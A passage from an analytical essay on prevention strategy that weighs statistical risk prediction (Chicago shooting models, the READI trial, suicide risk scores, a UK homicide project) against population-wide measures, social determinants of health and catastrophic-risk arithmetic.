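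A fairer measure is how much violence could still be prevented once an offender was easy to identify. Ending every violent career after the third conviction would have prevented 32% of convictions. Falk and colleagues put the figure at 53%, but they counted all the convictions of people who had four or more, including the first three, which would still have happened. Ending every career after the first conviction would have prevented 60%, because the other 40% were first convictions.

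The Swedish figures also show why base rates matter. Only 3.9% of the whole group ever had a violent conviction, but 44% of those with one got a second, 59% of those with two got a third, and 68% of those with three got a fourth. After a few convictions, even a crude prediction is right more often than not, but by then several people have already been hurt. Falk and colleagues acknowledge that first offences are particularly hard to predict because violent crime is uncommon.

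### Predicting who will be shot

The best test of prediction before the event comes from Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*. They trained a model on Chicago police records of 643,975 people, using more than 1,400 facts per person, such as age, past arrests and injuries, and the histories of people arrested with them. They tested it on data from a later period that was not used in training.

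The model predicted who would be shot, not who would shoot someone. Police made an arrest in fewer than 10% of Chicago's nonfatal shootings in the early 2010s, so a model trained on arrests would partly have predicted whom the police tended to suspect. Gunshot injuries are much harder to miss, because nearly all victims go to hospital and Illinois hospitals must report these injuries.

The table shows the results for the 18 months from April 2018. The third row covers everyone for whom the model made a prediction, which required at least one arrest or two reports as a victim in roughly the previous four years.

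| Group | Number of people | Share who were shot | Share of all the city's victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted risk | 500 | 16.6% | 2.0% |
| Highest predicted risk, larger group | 4,244 | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| Everyone with a prediction | 327,181 | 0.9% | 67% |
| Whole city | 2.7 million | 0.16% | 100% |

The 500 people the model ranked highest were 106 times as likely to be shot as the average Chicagoan, a strong result for such a rare event. Yet 417 of them were not shot, and 98% of the city's victims were not among them. A larger group includes more of the victims, but a smaller share of its members are shot. The model could not rank a third of all victims because they had too little recent contact with the police.

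Both parts of Rose's premise therefore hold, since most people flagged were false positives and most victims were not flagged. But the prediction could still be very useful. Heller and colleagues estimated that halving the risk of those 500 people would save society about $96 million, which would justify spending up to $190,900 on each person. Such a programme could be well worth its cost even if the city's total number of shootings stayed almost the same.

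Heller and colleagues found that the model did not exaggerate Black residents' risk on average, even though it relies on police records and the police stop and arrest Black residents more often. Black men made up 71% of actual victims. The model made a prediction for about 78% of Black male victims, but for half or fewer of the victims in other groups. The 4,244 people it ranked highest included almost no women, so a city that relied on the model alone would miss nearly all of its female victims.

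The full model did only somewhat better than a simple formula based on ten facts. Among the 4,244 people ranked at highest risk, the model identified 486 victims and the formula identified 419. Newer AI may do better, as in predicting disease, particularly with richer data. But some uncertainty would remain, because whether a bullet hits anyone is partly luck.

### READI Chicago: offering the people at risk a job

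A closely related model helped to choose participants for the Rapid Employment and Development Initiative, or READI Chicago. The programme offered men 18 months of paid work and cognitive behavioural therapy, which taught them to slow down and think in a confrontation. Bhatt, Heller and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence*, evaluated it in a randomised trial of 2,456 men. Some came from the model's list, some from outreach workers who knew the neighbourhoods, and some from jails and prisons.

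The selection identified men at high risk of being shot. Before the trial, 35% of them had already been shot, and they averaged more than 17 arrests. Over the next 20 months, there were 11 shooting and homicide victimisations for every 100 men in the control group. The University of Chicago Crime Lab (2023) put their rate at 52 times that of the average Chicagoan. The men could also be engaged, since 55% of those offered a place started the programme.

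It is less clear whether READI reduced violence. Before the trial, the researchers chose as their main outcome an index of three measures: being shot or killed, arrests for shootings and homicides, and arrests for other serious violence. The index did not change by a statistically significant amount.

Arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 65% among participants. In an earlier version of the analysis, Bhatt, Heller and colleagues (2023) put the fall at 2.1 arrests per 100 participants. They also estimated that participants were victims of shootings and homicides 18% less often but had 13% more arrests for other serious violence, although either difference could easily have been due to chance.

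The fall in shooting arrests is encouraging, but it could be due to chance. After adjusting for having tested three measures, the researchers calculated that a programme with no effect would produce a difference this large about 13% of the time. Their estimate that READI's benefits were 4 to 18 times its costs depends mostly on the same fall, because shootings are by far the most costly crimes in the calculation.

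The strongest results were among men referred by outreach workers, whom the researchers had planned to analyse separately. Those who took part had 79% fewer arrests for shootings and homicides and were victims of them 43% less often, and both differences remained statistically significant after adjustment for multiple comparisons. The improvement was concentrated among men whom the model also ranked as high risk. This may be because outreach workers recognised who was ready to change and the model's rankings showed who was in the most danger.

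That explanation came after the results, so another trial should test it. The University of Chicago Crime Lab (2025) cites other randomised trials in which programmes based on behavioural science reduced violence, which makes the finding more plausible. But READI shows that a high-risk strategy requires knowing what will help people at very high risk, as well as finding them.

### Chicago's police list

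The Chicago Police Department had already tried prediction, but acted on it differently. In 2013 it drew up a Strategic Subjects List of the 426 people a statistical model rated most likely to be involved in gun violence. The ratings were based largely on who had been arrested with them. The department sent the names to local commanders, who decided what to do. According to Fortune (2016), the original idea was for social workers to contact people on the list before they got hurt or hurt somebody else.

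Saunders and colleagues compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no less likely to be shot, and the list had no detectable effect on the city's homicides. But people on the list were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggest that some officers used the list to find suspects after shootings. People were not randomly assigned to the list, so unmeasured differences between the groups may explain part of these results.

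According to Chicago magazine, the police replied that the evaluation had tested an early version of the list and that the current one was more than three times as accurate. A more accurate list would not have addressed the main criticism. Jessica Saunders, who led the evaluation, told the magazine that officers had received little training in what the list meant or how to use it.

The department eventually abandoned its models, which had taken ten years and $3.8 million in federal grants to develop. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Former Predictive Risk Models* (2020) explains that the models predicted whether somebody would be a "party to violence", meaning either the victim or the offender in a shooting. This is a serious flaw if the police are to act on the result, because a likely victim needs protection and an officer cannot tell likely victims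 from likely offenders by a single score. The inspector's office also criticised unreliable scores, poorly trained officers and a lack of controls.

READI and the police list both began with a prediction about a small number of people, but the consequences of a false positive were very different. A man wrongly selected for READI got a job offer he could refuse, and the researchers did not share information about him with the police. A man wrongly placed on the police list might get more attention from officers. Heller and colleagues oppose using their own model for policing for this reason, and because it predicts who will be shot, not who will shoot someone.

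Chicago recorded 416 homicides in 2025, its fewest in six decades. WTTW News' *Community Violence Intervention Investments Have Helped Reverse Chicago’s Shooting, Homicide Trends* reports that safety improved most in areas with more public investment in community programmes. But homicide also fell in many other American cities in the same period, so, as in Glasgow, the city's total cannot show how much the programmes contributed.

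### The British homicide project

In April 2025 the civil liberties group Statewatch revealed that Britain's Ministry of Justice had been working on a "Homicide Prediction Project", which officials had since renamed "Sharing data to improve risk assessment". Statewatch obtained documents that described using police and government data on 100,000 to 500,000 people to look for characteristics that increase the risk of committing homicide.

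Statewatch said the data would cover people without convictions, including victims of crime, and would contain information about mental health, addiction and self-harm. The ministry replied that it had used data only on people with at least one conviction. It said the project was research into whether better data could improve existing assessments of people on probation, and that it would publish a report. It did not announce any plan to use the model in decisions about individuals.

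Restricting the project to people with convictions would raise the base rate, but probably not by enough. Suppose the group has 500,000 people and 1 in 10,000 of them commits homicide each year, ten times the rate in the general population. The imaginary 99% test would flag nearly all of the 50 people who would kill that year, along with about 5,000 who would not. No existing model is close to that accurate. A model with a more realistic likelihood ratio of 10 would wrongly flag about 1,000 people for each one it flagged correctly.

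That might be acceptable if the result were extra help with housing or addiction, but it would be very hard to justify longer imprisonment on that basis. But probation services already have to judge how dangerous people are, and a statistical model need only be better than their present assessments. Whether it is better depends on how it performs in published tests and on what officials do with the scores.

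### Suicide risk scores

Doctors have used questionnaires for decades to sort patients into high and low risk of suicide. Many researchers hoped that machine learning, which finds patterns in large sets of health records, would do this better. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) combined the results of 53 studies covering 35 million records and concluded that the models were no better than the questionnaires.

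For suicide, the studies that followed groups of patients over time had a combined sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 95%. About 0.7% of the patients in these studies died by suicide. In a group of 10,000 such patients, the results would look roughly like this:

| | Die by suicide | Do not die by suicide | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 32 | 497 | 529 |
| Rated low risk | 38 | 9,433 | 9,471 |
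| Total | 70 | 9,930 | 10,000 |

Only 6% of the patients flagged would die by suicide, and more than half of the deaths would be among the patients rated low risk.

Some published studies report much better figures, partly because of how they chose their subjects. A case-control study may compare equal numbers of people who harmed themselves and people who did not, which sets the base rate at 50%. A model with a likelihood ratio of 10 would then be correct for 91% of the people it flagged. Spittal and colleagues calculated that the same model would be correct for 17% of those it flagged among people leaving hospital after self-harm, 2% of whom die by suicide within a year, and for 0.1% of those it flagged in the general population. They judged only 3 of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias.

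Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are too inaccurate to use for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. In another review, *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) say the models' potential role is debated. One reason for disagreement is that a 6% chance of death is very high by the standards of preventive medicine. Doctors offer statins to people with a 15% chance of developing cardiovascular disease over ten years, and few of them think it is an error to treat the 85% who would not develop it.

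A simulation discussed by Spittal and colleagues found that contacting and following up flagged patients could be cost-effective at a sensitivity of only 17% and a specificity of 95%. The models already exceed that. The low rate of correct flags is therefore not a decisive objection to using them to prompt a phone call or an offer of therapy, though it is a much stronger objection if a flag leads to a stay in a psychiatric hospital that the patient does not want or need.

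The bigger problem is that most patients who go on to die by suicide were rated low risk. If a hospital reserves good care for patients rated high risk, it will withhold that care from most of those who die.

### Why many deaths occur among people rated low risk

Part of the explanation is the same arithmetic as in Rose's table for Down's syndrome. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* describes a Swedish study of 48,649 people admitted to hospital after a suicide attempt and followed for at least 21 years. The 74% who had no psychiatric diagnosis at the time accounted for 51% of the later suicides. These figures imply that people with a diagnosis had about 2.7 times the risk of those without one, but people without one outnumbered them by 2.8 to 1, so the two groups had almost the same number of suicides.

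Many studies count only the top 5% of patients as high risk. A lower threshold would identify more of the patients who go on to die by suicide, but it would also flag many more who do not.

A patient may also truthfully say on Monday that the crisis has passed, then lose a job or a relationship and be in danger again by Friday. Others hide how they feel because they are ashamed or do not want to be a burden. And staff in a busy emergency department have a reason to call a patient low risk if they have already decided to send that patient home.

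Clinicians rarely discover that these ratings are uninformative. If 0.7% of patients die by suicide, a doctor who rates every patient low risk will be right 99.3% of the time, so the ratings will seem to work.

### Care for every patient, and measures for everyone

Spittal and colleagues recommend giving all patients who come to hospital after self-harm an assessment of their needs, help with problems that can be changed, and aftercare that trials have shown to work. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* describes an Australian health service that put patients on a standard pathway of this sort, whatever their risk rating. Repeat visits for suicide attempts were 35% lower among those placed on the pathway. The comparison was not randomised, and growing patient numbers made it hard for staff to complete every part of the care.

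This is universal care within a high-risk group, since everyone who receives it has already come to a clinic in distress. But many people who die by suicide had no severe or lasting mental illness, and many had never told anyone they were thinking about it. A risk score cannot help someone who is not in the health service's records. Measures across the whole population can protect people whom nobody has identified, by reducing isolation and financial hardship, making help easier to reach and making everyday surroundings safer.

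They do not replace care for people in obvious danger. Someone who asks for help needs it regardless of the statistics, and in the Swedish study some small groups of patients had a very high risk of later suicide. The evidence against risk scores is a reason to stop using them to ration care, but patients in distress still need attention.

### What the break-even rule gives

The table applies the break-even rule to the groups above. As in the earlier examples, it assumes a programme that reaches 60% of the high-risk group and prevents half the cases among those it reaches. The last column gives the figure that a universal measure would have to exceed.

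| High-risk group | Share of cases in the group | Share of cases prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 500 Chicagoans ranked highest for being shot | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| The 2,456 men in the READI trial | about 6% | 1.8% |
| 4,244 Chicagoans ranked highest for being shot | 11.5% | 3.4% |
| Swedish offenders after a third violent conviction | 32% | 10% |
| Patients flagged for suicide | 45% of deaths among patients | 13.5% |

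A universal measure that prevented only 4% of shootings in Chicago would do better than any of the three programmes. Greening vacant lots in Philadelphia reduced gun assaults by about that much, though only near the lots. The assumption that a programme halves the risk is also generous. With READI's actual take-up of 55% and its uncertain 18% reduction in victimisation, a programme for men like those in the trial would prevent about 0.6% of the city's shootings. It might prevent more if participants also stopped shooting other people, which the rule doesn't include.

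For suicide, the high-risk strategy looks stronger, at least among patients. But if the treatment worked equally well for everybody, offering it to all 10,000 patients in the example would prevent 30% of the deaths, compared with 13.5% if only flagged patients were offered it. It would also mean offering treatment to 19 times as many people. A service with enough staff should treat everyone. The best argument for keeping the scores is that a service with only 500 places would save more lives by giving them to flagged patients than by choosing patients at random.

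The calculation for a whole country is less favourable to prediction. Suppose that only half of the people who die by suicide have health records that a model could use. The flagged group would then account for 22.5% of all suicide deaths, and the programme would prevent about 7%. A universal measure that prevented 8% would do better, and could reach people with no records.

### Data on everyone

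A high-risk strategy acts on a few people but has to examine many more to find them. Heller and colleagues needed the records of nearly 644,000 people to produce a useful list of 500. One version of the Chicago police model covered 398,684 people, according to Filter, about 15% of the city's population. Almost all of them lost some privacy without receiving any protection in return.

Rose's paradox therefore also applies to the high-risk strategy, since everyone in the database bears a small burden and very few can benefit. The burden may be slight if researchers remove the names and keep the data from the police. It is heavier if an employer or an officer can see a person's score, or if people avoid asking for help because they fear a record of it will count against them.

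People who run such models are also under constant pressure to collect more data. A third of Chicago's shooting victims were missing from the model because they had little or no recent contact with the police. To rank them, the city would need data on the remaining 2.4 million residents, only about 1 in 1,700 of whom was shot during the 18 months. A guardian AI looking for rarer kinds of violence would have to monitor far more people for each case it found.

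## Social determinants of health: how far upstream should prevention go?

Risk scores are used to predict what will happen to people in their current circumstances, but much of public health aims to change those circumstances. It focuses on the social determinants of health, the conditions in which people are born, live and work that affect their health, such as income, housing and schooling. If these conditions underlie most illness, then salt in bread and lead in petrol are fairly late causes, and prevention should start further back. But poverty has causes too, so it is hard to say how far back prevention should go.

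### The Whitehall studies

The best-known evidence comes from the first Whitehall study, in which Rose and other researchers examined 17,530 male British civil servants in the late 1960s. Brunner (2007), in *Biology and Health Inequality*, points out that all the men had stable office jobs and free health care. Yet clerical staff died of heart disease at 2.2 times the rate of senior administrators, and the professional and executive staff ranked between them died at 1.6 times that rate.

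Researchers call this stepwise pattern the social gradient. With a gradient, much of the harm falls on people in the middle, so a programme only for the poor would not be enough. Suppose 5% of the men were senior administrators, 75% were in the middle grades and 20% were clerks. If everyone had the administrators' risk, there would be 41% fewer deaths from heart disease, and about two thirds of the deaths avoided would be in the middle grades.

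Smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol and other standard risk factors together explained only a third of the gradient. Cholesterol explained none of it, since the senior men had slightly higher levels. Cholesterol may still be a cause of incidence in Rose's sense, helping to explain why one country has more heart disease than another.

A second study, Whitehall II, began in 1985 and has followed 6,895 men and 3,413 women. Brunner, who works on it, suspects that low rank itself causes chronic stress, because having little control over their work triggers people's stress responses too often. He cites the biologist Robert Sapolsky, who found that low-ranking male baboons had more of the stress hormone cortisol and less of the protective kind of cholesterol. Baboons do not smoke or drink, so neither habit can explain the difference.

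Habits may matter more among civil servants than the early results suggested, because a single examination is a poor record of how somebody lives for decades. In 2010 Stringhini and colleagues reported that smoking, drinking, diet and exercise explained 42% of the gradient in deaths in Whitehall II when measured once and 72% when measured repeatedly. That leaves less of the gradient for stress to explain directly, although stress could also lead people to smoke.

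The gradient might also arise because healthier or abler people win promotion. Brunner replies with a study of British children born in 1970. Those who scored badly on tests at 22 months tended to catch up if their parents were affluent, while high scorers with poor parents fell back. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because tests of toddlers are imprecise and some children with unusual first scores would have moved towards the average for their social class anyway.

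### From Whitehall to the World Health Organization

Michael Marmot, who directed the Whitehall studies, later chaired a World Health Organization (WHO) commission on social determinants. Its 2008 report concluded that "social injustice kills on a grand scale" and called for countries to close the health gap in a generation. Goldberg (2009) quotes some of its figures in *In Support of a Broad Model of Public Health*. For instance, Indigenous Australian men lived 17 years less than other Australian men.

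WHO's *World report on social determinants of health equity* (2025) checks progress against the commission's targets:

| Target for 2040 | Position in the 2025 report |
|---|---|
| Halve the gap in life expectancy between social groups within countries | Where there are data, the gap has often widened |
| Cut deaths of children under five by 90% | Down by half between 2000 and 2023 |
| Fewer than 16 maternal deaths per 100,000 births | 197 in 2023, down from 328 in 2000 |

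If maternal deaths keep falling at the same rate, there will still be about 135 per 100,000 births in 2040. People in the country with the highest life expectancy live 33 years longer than people in the country with the lowest. WHO also reports that 3.8 billion people lack social protection such as child benefits and paid sick leave, and that ending wealth-related inequality within low- and middle-income countries could save 1.8 million children a year.

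The last figure is correct only if the inequality itself causes the deaths. If children in poor families die more often partly because their villages are far from a hospital, making the families richer would not prevent all of the extra deaths.

The report's 14 recommendations fall into four areas and cover nearly all of public policy. The first area is economic: progressive taxes to pay for universal public services, wider social protection, and regulation of businesses that damage health. The second covers discrimination, war and migration, and includes reparations for the effects of colonisation. The third covers climate change and digital technology. The fourth is government itself, and includes more money and power for local authorities.

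### Fundamental causes

The American sociologists Bruce Link and Jo Phelan made the strongest theoretical case for starting so far upstream. In 1995 they argued that social position is a "fundamental cause" of disease because it brings resources, such as money, knowledge and useful connections, that help people avoid almost any danger. Blocking one route from poverty to illness therefore doesn't separate the two for long.

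In the nineteenth century, poor people in cities were more likely to drink dirty water. Piped water removed that risk. Then scientists discovered that smoking kills, and better-educated people gave it up sooner, so cigarettes became a new reason for the poor to die younger. A new screening test or drug can have the same effect if wealthier patients get it first.

If the theory is right that resources protect health by helping people avoid disease, social position should matter less for diseases that nobody knows how to avoid. Phelan, Link and colleagues tested this prediction in 2004 with American death records and found that the social gradient was steeper for the more preventable causes of death.

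But the theory is about the gap in health between rich and poor, which can persist even as both groups become much healthier. Piped water saved a great many poor people even though inequality remained. The theory therefore implies that a government must act on poverty itself to close the gap, but not that it must do so to prevent illness.

### Where does the chain end?

Even a fundamental cause of disease has earlier causes. A man may have a heart attack because of high blood pressure, which comes partly from salty food. He eats that food because it is cheap and he works long hours for low pay. His pay depends on his schooling and on labour law, and these depend on who has political power. At each step, someone can fairly argue that prevention should begin one step earlier.

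Goldberg reports that the philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan raised a version of this problem in response to Norman Daniels and two colleagues, who had used the social gradient to argue for a fairer distribution of health care. Sreenivasan asked why, if unequal wealth makes people ill, they did not simply recommend redistributing the wealth. His question is harder to avoid in light of Whitehall, where the gradient persisted among people who already had free health care.

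The concept of a cause doesn't determine how far upstream prevention should go, so any limit needs a separate reason. One possible reason is that evidence weakens further upstream. Suppose that cutting any factor in a causal chain by 10% cuts the next by 5%. A 10% cut one step before the harm then reduces the harm by 5%, but the same cut four steps before reduces it by only about 0.6%. Detecting an effect eight times smaller takes a trial with roughly 64 times as many people. The Harvard-based Petrie-Flom Center (2013) acknowledges that people in public health are uncertain about what is still worth doing and how best to do it.

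A small effect on one disease may still be worthwhile, because distant causes contribute to many diseases. If low pay contributed to ten equally common diseases in this way, the 0.6% reductions would together prevent slightly more cases than a 5% fall in one of them. A trial measuring only one disease would probably miss the benefit. Advocates of upstream action can therefore be right about its importance but unable to prove it, which makes a large and expensive policy harder to justify.

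Cost is a better guide in principle. Prevention should move further upstream as long as each pound spent there prevents more harm than it would closer to the patient. This can favour upstream measures such as removing lead from petrol, which did a lot of good. But it is unfair to judge an anti-poverty programme by health alone, because poor families have other uses for money, and a government may reasonably help them even if their health doesn't improve.

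Loss of consent would be a strong reason to stop moving prevention further upstream, but it depends more on whether a measure is compulsory than on how far upstream it acts. A family can refuse a cash grant, which acts very far upstream, while nobody in the area can refuse fluoride in the water. Individual taxpayers cannot refuse to fund the grant, though they can vote against it.

The last of the four is limited remit, meaning that a particular body has authority over some causes and not others. It is the only one that can provide a firm line, but that line determines who may act, and causes beyond it remain for others to deal with.

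### Giving people money

Income is one upstream cause that researchers can change at random. Two large American trials have recently done so.

In Baby's First Years, researchers recruited 1,000 low-income mothers from maternity wards in four areas in 2018 and 2019. They gave 400 of the mothers $333 a month and the other 600 $20 a month. *Cash Transfers and Their Effect on Maternal and Young Children's Health* (Duncan, Magnuson and colleagues, 2025) reports the results around the children's fourth birthdays. The nonprofit OpenResearch ran the second trial in Texas and Illinois, with low-income adults aged 21 to 40. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports its health results.

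| | Baby's First Years | OpenResearch |
|---|---|---|
| Larger payment | $333 a month to 400 mothers | $1,000 a month to 1,000 adults |
| Comparison payment | $20 a month to 600 mothers | $50 a month to 2,000 adults |
| Period studied | 4 years | 3 years |
| Increase in household income | 18% | About 40% |
| Physical health | No detectable improvement | No detectable improvement |
| Mental health | No detectable improvement | Less stress at first, but the benefit faded |

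These results are evidence against large benefits, not just inconclusive findings from small samples. In Baby's First Years, mothers with the larger payment had more symptoms of depression by 0.04 standard deviations. The range of uncertainty ran from an improvement of 0.08 to a worsening of 0.17, so a substantial benefit is unlikely. In the OpenResearch trial, which used blood tests as well as questionnaires, researchers could rule out an effect as large as the ordinary correlation between income and health would suggest. People with the larger payment went to hospital more often but were no healthier.

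The money did change some things. *Income and Maternal/Child Health*, McConnell and Parker's editorial on Baby's First Years, reports that mothers who received the larger payment spent more time on activities that help children develop, and that their families ate more fruit and vegetables. But both groups of mothers reported similar levels of hardship and worry, according to the trial researchers' summary for J-PAL, a network that promotes randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes.

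The children's health may also have been hard to improve. McConnell and Parker note that the trial left out babies who needed intensive care, and that few healthy four-year-olds have had time to develop a chronic illness. In September 2026, DUPRI's *Cash transfers to mothers with low income may slow biological aging* reported that the larger payments in the same trial caused a small difference in a chemical marker on the children's DNA that researchers associate with better health in adulthood. This result is a reason to keep following the children, but a better marker does not always lead to better health. Clofibrate also improved a marker, and the men who took it had a higher death rate.

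### Do the trials test the theory?

Duncan and colleagues offer three explanations for their results. Cash may not affect health, its effects may take longer to appear, or an 18% rise in income may be too little to overcome the other disadvantages of poverty. Defenders of the upstream view prefer the last two, and add that a temporary payment to scattered families is not a structural change. The mothers stayed in the same neighbourhoods, with the same schools, landlords and employers, and everyone knew the payments would end.

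The objection that the payments were too small is now hard to sustain, since OpenResearch paid three times as much and physical health still did not improve. The objection about timing is stronger. Heart disease takes decades to develop, and if social rank affects health through a lifetime of stress, three years of extra money at age 30 may be too late and too brief to help. The trials also coincided with the pandemic, when government aid raised many families' incomes, including those of families in the comparison groups.

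Rose's work supports the structural reply, since a trial within one society cannot detect the effect of something everyone there shares, such as weak employment law. But if every failed measure is taken as evidence that prevention should have gone further upstream, no result could count against the theory. Advocates of structural change should say what it would improve and by when, and then look for a fair comparison, for instance between regions that introduce a reform in different years.

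Money has much clearer effects where people lack basic necessities. In rural Kenya, a charity gave one-time payments of $1,000 to more than 10,000 poor households in randomly chosen villages. Researchers reported in 2025 that deaths in the first year of life fell by about half. The gains were largest near health centres with doctors, and for families who received the money around the time of a birth. Cash could prevent deaths directly there because mothers who could afford to stop work and travel gave birth in a hospital.

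Together, the trials are good evidence against the inference that, because poorer people are sicker, modest extra income will soon make them well. They provide much less evidence about the health effects of growing up in a more equal society, which no randomised trial has tested.

### Do population measures widen the gap?

In 2008, Katherine Frohlich and Louise Potvin built on Link and Phelan's work to argue that Rose's strategy can widen health inequalities. *A conceptual framework for selecting appropriate populations for public health interventions* summarises their reasoning. A campaign about diet does not change poverty or poor schooling, and people with more money and education are better able to act on the advice.

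Much depends on the choice of measure. For example, suppose the better-off half of a hypothetical population has a 5% risk of some disease and the poorer half has a 10% risk.

| Measure | Better-off half | Poorer half | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 10% | 7.5% | 5 points |
| Campaign that cuts risk by 30% among the better-off and 10% among the poor | 3.5% | 9% | 6.25% | 5.5 points |
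| Price rise that cuts risk by 10% among the better-off and 20% among the poor | 4.5% | 8% | 6.25% | 3.5 points |

The campaign and the price rise prevent the same number of cases, but one widens the gap and the other narrows it.

Lindsay McLaren and two colleagues responded to this criticism in 2010, in *Rose's population strategy of prevention need not increase social inequalities in health*. They distinguished structural measures, which change the conditions people live in, from "agentic" ones, which rely on individuals to change their own behaviour. It is mainly the agentic measures that favour people with more resources. Results from Scotland and Sweden support their argument. The poorest areas gained most from Scotland's minimum price for alcohol, and the most polluted neighbourhoods gained most from Sweden's removal of lead from petrol.

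Structural measures can still be unfair. The minimum price also took money from dependent drinkers who kept drinking. A measure that widens the gap may be worth adopting anyway, since even the campaign in the table leaves the poorer half healthier than before. Frohlich and Potvin wanted to supplement Rose's strategy with extra work for what they called vulnerable populations, whose shared circumstances expose them to many risks at once. Adding this work seems better than withholding a campaign from everybody.

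### How much belongs to public health?

Even if poverty makes people ill, health officials may be the wrong people to fight it. Mark Rothstein, an American professor of law and medicine, made this case in *Rethinking the Meaning of Public Health* in 2002, and again in reply to Goldberg. He would reserve the term "public health" for what officials do when they use specific legal powers to protect the population, after weighing private rights against the public interest. By this definition, even a state-run clinic for poor patients provides individual care rather than public health.

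Rothstein's main concern in *The Limits of Public Health* (2009) is coercion. Health officials can quarantine people, seize property and order medical examinations, and the public tolerates this because the powers have narrow purposes. The paper's list of root causes of bad health includes war, famine, crime, income inequality and unresponsive governments. If all of these are public health problems, it becomes unclear what the powers are for. Rothstein also doubts that epidemiologists know how to end a war, and fears that they would lose the trust they need during an epidemic if they claimed such a large agenda.

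Richard Epstein, a legal scholar with largely libertarian views, draws a similar line for economic reasons. His paper *In Defense of the "Old" Public Health* (2004) proposes limiting compulsion mostly to infectious diseases and to harms that people impose on others, such as pollution. He argues that wider intervention reduces wealth and freedom, which eventually harms health. His rule would allow a ban on leaded petrol but gives little support to a minimum alcohol price meant to protect drinkers' own health.

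Gostin and Bloche (2003), in *The Politics of Public Health*, had already answered an earlier version of Epstein's argument. They concede that well-meant rules can have hidden costs. Requiring hospitals to treat uninsured patients for free, for example, shifts the expense to other patients and burdens ordinary workers more than the rich. But they accuse Epstein of presenting moral judgments as economics. He objects to laws against HIV discrimination because they let people pass on the costs of risky behaviour, yet he would let fast-food companies pass on the costs of unhealthy meals. They also argue that public health has widened because heart disease and cancer have replaced infections as the main causes of death.

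The cash trials are a problem for Epstein as well as for his opponents. If an extra $1,000 a month does not improve Americans' health within three years, the smaller losses caused by most regulations are unlikely to harm it much in that time.

Goldberg argues against Rothstein that a health service forbidden to address the main causes of illness will achieve little. This claims too much, because vaccination and sanitation saved millions of lives without ending poverty. His historical point is better: nineteenth-century health reformers were social reformers too, so Rothstein's narrow view is not obviously the traditional one. The narrow view also hasn't reliably prevented abuse. American states forcibly sterilised people in the name of public health, and the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law in 1927, when practice was presumably closer to Rothstein's model.

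Rothstein and Goldberg agree more than their articles suggest. Rothstein wants health experts to study root causes, inform the public and help design remedies, and Goldberg shares his fear of government overreach. They disagree about whether identifying a social cause of illness should give public health officials the authority to act on it, and here Rothstein's position is safer. A health department can show that evictions make people ill, and press the government to prevent them, without acquiring the power to set rents.

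## Catastrophes that one person could cause: where the arithmetic changes

Each case of illness that a government prevents by lowering cholesterol or poverty is a gain, however many cases remain. If a country has 10,000 fatal heart attacks a year and a new policy halves that number, 5,000 fewer people die of heart attacks each year. The harm falls in proportion to the number of cases, and comparing strategies by the share of cases they prevent, as the break-even rule does, depends on this.

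Harm is no longer proportional to the number of cases when a single case is a catastrophe. Suppose ten people would each release a germ that kills most of humanity if nobody stopped them. Stopping five of them halves the number of attackers, but most of humanity still dies.

### When one success is enough

A population strategy can still help in some cases. Suppose that people's willingness to commit mass destruction follows a normal curve, and that 1 person in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, is willing enough to act. By the same calculation as for blood pressure, a measure that moved everyone a tenth of a standard deviation away from violence would reduce that number by 39%, to about 4,850.

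A high-risk programme would be unlikely to match that. If it reached 60% of the 8,000 and changed the minds of half of those it reached, it would reduce their number by only 30%. It would also have to find them, and because they are so rare, even a test with 99% sensitivity and specificity would wrongly flag about 80 million people.

The 39% is optimistic, though. A tenth of a standard deviation is a large change for a whole population, slightly larger than the estimated effect of halved blood lead on a child's test scores. Nobody has measured this trait or shown that it follows a normal curve so far from the average. If four-fifths of the 8,000 had a separate reason to attack that the measure did not affect, such as a delusion, the total would fall by only 8%.

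Even the full 39% may make little difference to the risk of catastrophe. If N people each have a chance p of succeeding, and they act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

The table applies this to the 8,000 people, before and after the shift.

| Each person's chance of success | Risk with 8,000 people | Risk with 4,850 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.97% | 99.2% |
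| 1 in 100,000 | 7.7% | 4.7% |

In the first row, the expected number of successes falls from 8 to about 5, but a single success is enough to cause a catastrophe. In the second row, the expected number falls from 0.08 to 0.05. Two successes are then so unlikely that stopping an attacker who would have succeeded usually prevents the catastrophe, so the risk falls almost in proportion to the number of attackers.

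What matters is the expected number of successes, N × p:

| Expected successes | Risk | Risk after halving the number of people | Relative fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 49% |
| 1 | 63% | 39% | 38% |
| 3 | 95% | 78% | 18% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.3% | 0.7% |

Changing people's dispositions therefore helps a great deal when fewer than one successful attack is expected, but hardly at all when many are. It works best alongside measures that make an attack harder. Cutting each person's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 would lower the risk from near certainty to 7.7%, and the shift in attitudes would make much difference only after that cut.

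Technology can also raise the chance of success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack and finds that AI increases the risk in seven of them. The increases come from changes in the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage done, with no single factor dominating. The paper warns against relying on its exact figures, and cyberattacks are not mass destruction. But if AI had a similar effect on the most dangerous weapons, N and p would both rise, and a shift in attitudes that once cut the risk by a third might barely change it.

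### Buying time

These figures leave out time. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, built a model that includes time, partly to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. In the model, E people or states can end civilisation, and each has a chance P of doing so in any year. Civilisation survives for y years with probability (1 − P)^(Ey), and the median survival time is about 0.7 ÷ (E × P) years.

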